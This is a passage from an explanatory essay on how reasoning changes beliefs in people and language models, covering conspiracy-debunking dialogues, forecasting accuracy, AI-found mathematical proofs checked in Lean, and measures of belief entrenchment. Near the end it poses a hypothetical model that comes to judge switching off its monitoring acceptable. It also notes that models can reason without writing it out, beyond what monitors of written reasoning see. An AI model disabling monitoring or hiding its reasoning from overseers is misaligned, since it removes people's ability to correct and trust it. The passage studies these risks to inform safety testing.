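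So these believers responded more to content than to charm. But the weak version removed facts, sources and reasoned rebuttal together, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether reasoning alone would have changed people's minds. In that version, the AI also still told people that their theory was false, so some of the remaining 3.8 points may have come from trust in its testimony.

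The conversations suggest that new facts caused much of the effect. In the first experiment, about 47% of the AI's distinct claims were specific facts, for example that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Only about 4% were inferences, for example that faking the landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for 50 years. Someone who had never heard of the rod could conditionalize on it in the ordinary way. The point about secrecy is closer to pure argument, since most people could have worked it out for themselves. These shares don't measure how much each kind of claim contributed, because a rare claim can still matter a great deal. A better test of argument alone would have the AI reason only from facts the participant had already accepted.

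Familiarity with the opposing arguments mattered less here than at Harvard. People who had heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as people who had heard few. Perhaps the AI gave them details they hadn't come across, whereas the Harvard experts already knew what Soares would say. It may also be easier to change someone's mind about the Moon landing, where records can contradict a particular claim, than about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

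### How the forecasts have scored

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the first 38, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
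|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that affected all four. We therefore can't multiply the ratios between the columns, which would make the outcomes together about 65 times as likely by the specialists' forecasts as by the superforecasters'.

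Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Specialists had also expected faster progress in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the specialists may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress everywhere.

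Later forecasts have had a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, forecasting only a year ahead. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But like the tournament's forecasters, they underestimated progress on two other tests. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

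In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't support the idea that people who were more nearly right about AI progress are also right about the danger. Fast progress still bears on the sceptics' estimates, because much of their disagreement with the worried group was about timing. A sceptic who expected AI to displace humans around 2450, and who thought the following centuries quite dangerous, should move some of that danger into this century if the date now looks much closer. The size of the change depends on why they thought the next few decades were safe. If their only reason was that the technology would take so long, they have lost most of it. A gold medal in mathematics should matter much less to someone who thought that even a very capable AI would find it hard to kill everyone.

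## AI systems that change their beliefs by computing

Experiments on people rarely separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of new facts, because most conversations supply both. The two are easier to separate in language models, because researchers can give a model a question and nothing else, then see whether its answer changes as it reasons.

### An answer that changes partway through

In one of Lombrozo's examples, someone asks GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. It answers no, then multiplies 700 by 0.6, gets 420 and corrects itself without anyone telling it that its first answer was wrong.

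This can happen because a language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each next word depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. When GPT-4 gave its first answer, the only text before it was the question, but by its second answer the text also included a finished multiplication. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought.

Language models often answer more accurately when they write out their steps, especially on harder problems. Lombrozo attributes part of this benefit to training text, in which closely related things often appear together and distantly related things seldom do. A model is therefore unreliable when it guesses a distant connection directly, but it can often work out the connection through short steps between things that did appear together.

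### How thinking can produce knowledge

Lombrozo describes four kinds of learning by thinking and finds examples of each in people and in AI systems.

| Kind | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Someone tries to explain how a zipper works and finds that they don't fully know | Systems trained to predict explanations as well as solutions draw better general conclusions |
| Simulation | Someone pictures three interlocking gears to see which way the last one turns | A system uses what it has learned about its environment to generate extra practice |
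| Analogy | Darwin compares natural selection with selective breeding | A language model recalls and explains a few similar problems before solving a new one |
| Reasoning | Someone who knows it is Wednesday, and that a car park is off limits on Wednesdays, realises they can't park there today | GPT-4 works out a percentage and corrects its answer |

Lombrozo explains that thinking can teach people something new because the same information can be easy or hard to use depending on its form. You can see at once that 1944 is even, but it takes more work to see this from MCMXLIV. Thinking can put information into a form that other mental processes can use. Ana's sister helped her put what she knew into such a form by connecting the garage with the empty driveway.

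What people learn this way counts as knowledge only if it is true. Valid deduction from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, but explanation, simulation and analogy do not. Lombrozo expects them to be somewhat reliable anyway, because evolution, experience or deliberate design has shaped them. That is a good reason to trust an AI system's thinking on questions like those it trained on, but a weaker reason to trust it on unfamiliar questions.

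### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The clearest successes are in mathematics. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two square matrices with n rows each takes about n³ multiplications, or eight when n is 2. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum. He couldn't find a proof, and eventually realised that this was because seven are enough.

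Strassen's method also works for larger matrices, by cutting each into quarters and treating the quarters as single numbers. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n to the power log₂7, or about 2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down.

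In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) reports that many researchers expected the exponent to be exactly 2. By 2024, better methods had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, and human researchers then found their own proofs. On 24 November it released another AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n to the power 9/4 is ten times n².

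The November proof works by contradiction. If someone had a faster method, they could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But repeated shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size that another theorem sets.

A logically omniscient reasoner would always have been certain of 9/4, since it follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. But in 2024 a researcher could still rationally expect 2, because the upper limit had been falling for decades and nobody had yet found the 111-page argument that rules out 2.

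An earlier result shows that a model may need very little input. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI reports that mathematicians widely believed this for decades, until one of its models disproved it in 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof came from "a straightforward query to a chatbot". The model had learned a lot of mathematics in training, but the query gave it no new evidence about the conjecture.

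### Learning from a computer's check

A system that finds a proof learns by thinking, but most people who come to believe the theorem learn from an observation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a proof by Anthropic's AI model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people can find out whether it is correct by looking at the result of the check instead of reading the proof.

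Someone who hears that Lean has accepted a proof can conditionalize on this in the ordinary way. Suppose a mathematician had a credence of 0.05 that the exponent was 9/4. She thought the chance that Lean would accept a proof of this in 2026 was 0.01 if it was true and one in a million if it was false, to allow for a fault in the checker. The news multiplies her odds by 10,000, which raises her credence to 0.998 even if she hasn't read any of the argument.

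She does have to trust the checking program and understand the statement it checked. Maier notes that the file stating the matrix theorem is short and readable. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), outsiders rebuilt the proof and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages. This gives her another observation, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both checkers.

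Believing a theorem for this reason is different from understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that another of OpenAI's proofs is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the October result on matrices. Readers who follow such an argument step by step are learning by thinking too, and unlike those who rely on the check, they may see how to use its ideas elsewhere.

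### Measuring whether a model's beliefs are entrenched

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean. Conservation of expected evidence still offers a partial test of a model's reasoning, because its belief at the start shouldn't let us predict which way it will move on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They use "belief" loosely, for the confidence that a model's text expresses, and leave open whether models have beliefs as people do. Their method has four steps:

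1. They ask a model a question with two possible answers and have it reason in separate steps.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the question and the steps in order. It gives a probability for one of the answers before the first step and again after each step.
3. They subtract the earlier probability (the prior belief) from the later one (the final belief) to get the change, Δb.
4. Across many questions, they fit the straight line Δb = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief. The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score.

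If the changes average zero whatever the model's initial belief, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if the slope β₁ is 0.1 and the intercept β₀ is −0.05, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.03 on average, and a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03.

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks. In the first, the models forecast events that happened after their training data ended. In the second, they judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. In the third, they decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves. They were told to consider that they might be wrong, told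 to argue only for what they already believed, or given no special instructions. The table averages the scores over all six models and all three instruction settings.

| Average score per step | Reasoning alone | Debating a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 0.14 |

When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. In forecasting debates, none of the 18 scores clearly differed from zero. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped overall, lowering the average score from 0.075 with no instructions to 0.072.

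Each score applies to a single step, so even small scores like these can add up. With the line in the example above, a model that starts at 0.6 would on average reach about 0.76 after ten steps, without finding anything new.

For forecasting, He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measured as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. When models reasoned alone, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to an error slightly below 0.25, and a score of about 0.04 corresponded to an error above 0.25. They found no such link for conference decisions on papers, perhaps because those decisions are inconsistent. Even so, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

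DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched of the six models. Its developers had trained it to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Newer models trained in a similar way may also be less entrenched than the other five, but He and colleagues did not study such training systematically.

### What the score can miss

A model can score zero without following the rule. If thinking raised every probability by 0.05, we could predict each change perfectly, but the slope would be zero because the change would be the same from every starting point.

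A positive score can also come from good reasoning that follows an overcautious first answer. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to many claims of which 90% are true, and 0.3 to many of which 10% are true. If careful thought moves the first group to 0.9 and the second to 0.1, the slope is 1, far above any score in the study. The model has still broken the rule, but only because its first answers were too cautious. The link with accuracy suggests that this isn't the main explanation for the forecasting results. We can't tell whether it is for the results on opinions, because nobody can score those answers.

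Using a judge raises a further problem. He and colleagues used one because models often state their own confidence badly, but they told the judge to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. The score may therefore partly measure how one-sided text affects GPT-4o, the judge in the main experiments, rather than how the first model's answer would have changed. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 questions each), but this shows that different readers respond to the text in similar ways, not what the first model would have answered. Asking that model to answer after each step, in a separate copy of the conversation, would be a more direct test.

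Random errors by the judge are less worrying. If the judge happens to set the first probability too high, the next one will tend to be lower. Such errors would lower the score, so they can't explain why most scores were positive.

### Longer reasoning where nobody can check the answer

A checker makes extra thinking much more useful. If each attempt at a proof has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts works is over 99%, and Lean can be used to identify it. Without a checker, there is no reliable way to tell which of the 5,000 answers is right.

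Research on AI safety often has no checker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge safety research proposals by comparing the models' choices with those of experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but where researchers were strongly confident, it rose from 59% to 68%.

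Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a one-to-five scale. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most others were close to 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to rank the models.

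Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned as much as possible. When it scored proposals one at a time, extra reasoning raised its result from 46% to 58%. No other model gained from extra reasoning in both settings. Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

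Agreement with ten researchers is an imperfect measure of good judgement. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at open-ended judgement than at problems with checkable answers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on work published up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the researchers' work in their chances of success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets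 Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

More accurate answers need not come with better calibration. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time after brief reasoning and says it is 70% sure. If longer reasoning makes it right 75% of the time but 95% sure, it has become more accurate but is now overconfident by 20 percentage points. *TASTE* measures how often models pick the right proposal, so Fable 5's gain doesn't show that its confidence became more reliable. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence can grow without justification as it reasons. They also cite work by Gema and colleagues on "inverse scaling", in which more time to reason leads to worse results.

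### Testing at one length of reasoning

If a model's conclusions can change with thinking time alone, a safety test at one length of reasoning doesn't show what it will conclude at another. Suppose that at each step a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of concluding that it is acceptable to switch off its monitoring, and that it never reverses that conclusion. This will happen in about 1% of 100-step test runs, but it is almost certain in a task of 100,000 steps. The chance could vary from step to step, and longer reasoning could help a model notice its mistakes, but short tests can't show whether either will happen.

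How much of its earlier thinking a model can keep also affects how well it performs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar environments when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning. Someone who tested only the first set-up would have badly underestimated the model.

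Developers can test a model at several reasoning lengths, including the longest they expect in use, and check whether its answers are still changing. But they can't limit or monitor a model's thinking just by limiting or reading what it writes. Levine notes that new models can increasingly reason without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets of test questions without a written chain of thought. The Martingale Score would miss any change of mind that didn't appear in the text.

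### Which formal guarantees carry over

Some theorems apply to language models because they apply to every program. The argument about Oracle and Contrary shows that no model can be coherent about all of arithmetic, however long it runs. The betting arguments also apply if we treat a model's stated probabilities as prices. In the *TASTE* experiments, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a model gives a proposal a 0.65 probability of being the better one when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. A trader could pay the model $40 for a ticket worth $100 if that proposal is better, sell the ticket back for $65 and keep the $25 difference whichever proposal is better.

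The guarantees for logical inductors don't carry over to language models. They require probabilities that no efficient trader can exploit without limit, and ordinary training gives no assurance that a language model's probabilities meet this condition. Even if they did, the guarantees would cover only the long run. Given He and colleagues' results, we also can't assume that a model's beliefs satisfy conservation of expected evidence, and there is no working heuristic estimator that could provide beliefs that do.

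A computer-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee, but only that the theorem follows from the axioms. This holds even if the model that found the proof is badly calibrated or was trying to mislead its users. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Levine describes a hypothetical tool that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. For a question such as which safety proposal to fund, nobody has yet found a precise statement that a checker could test.
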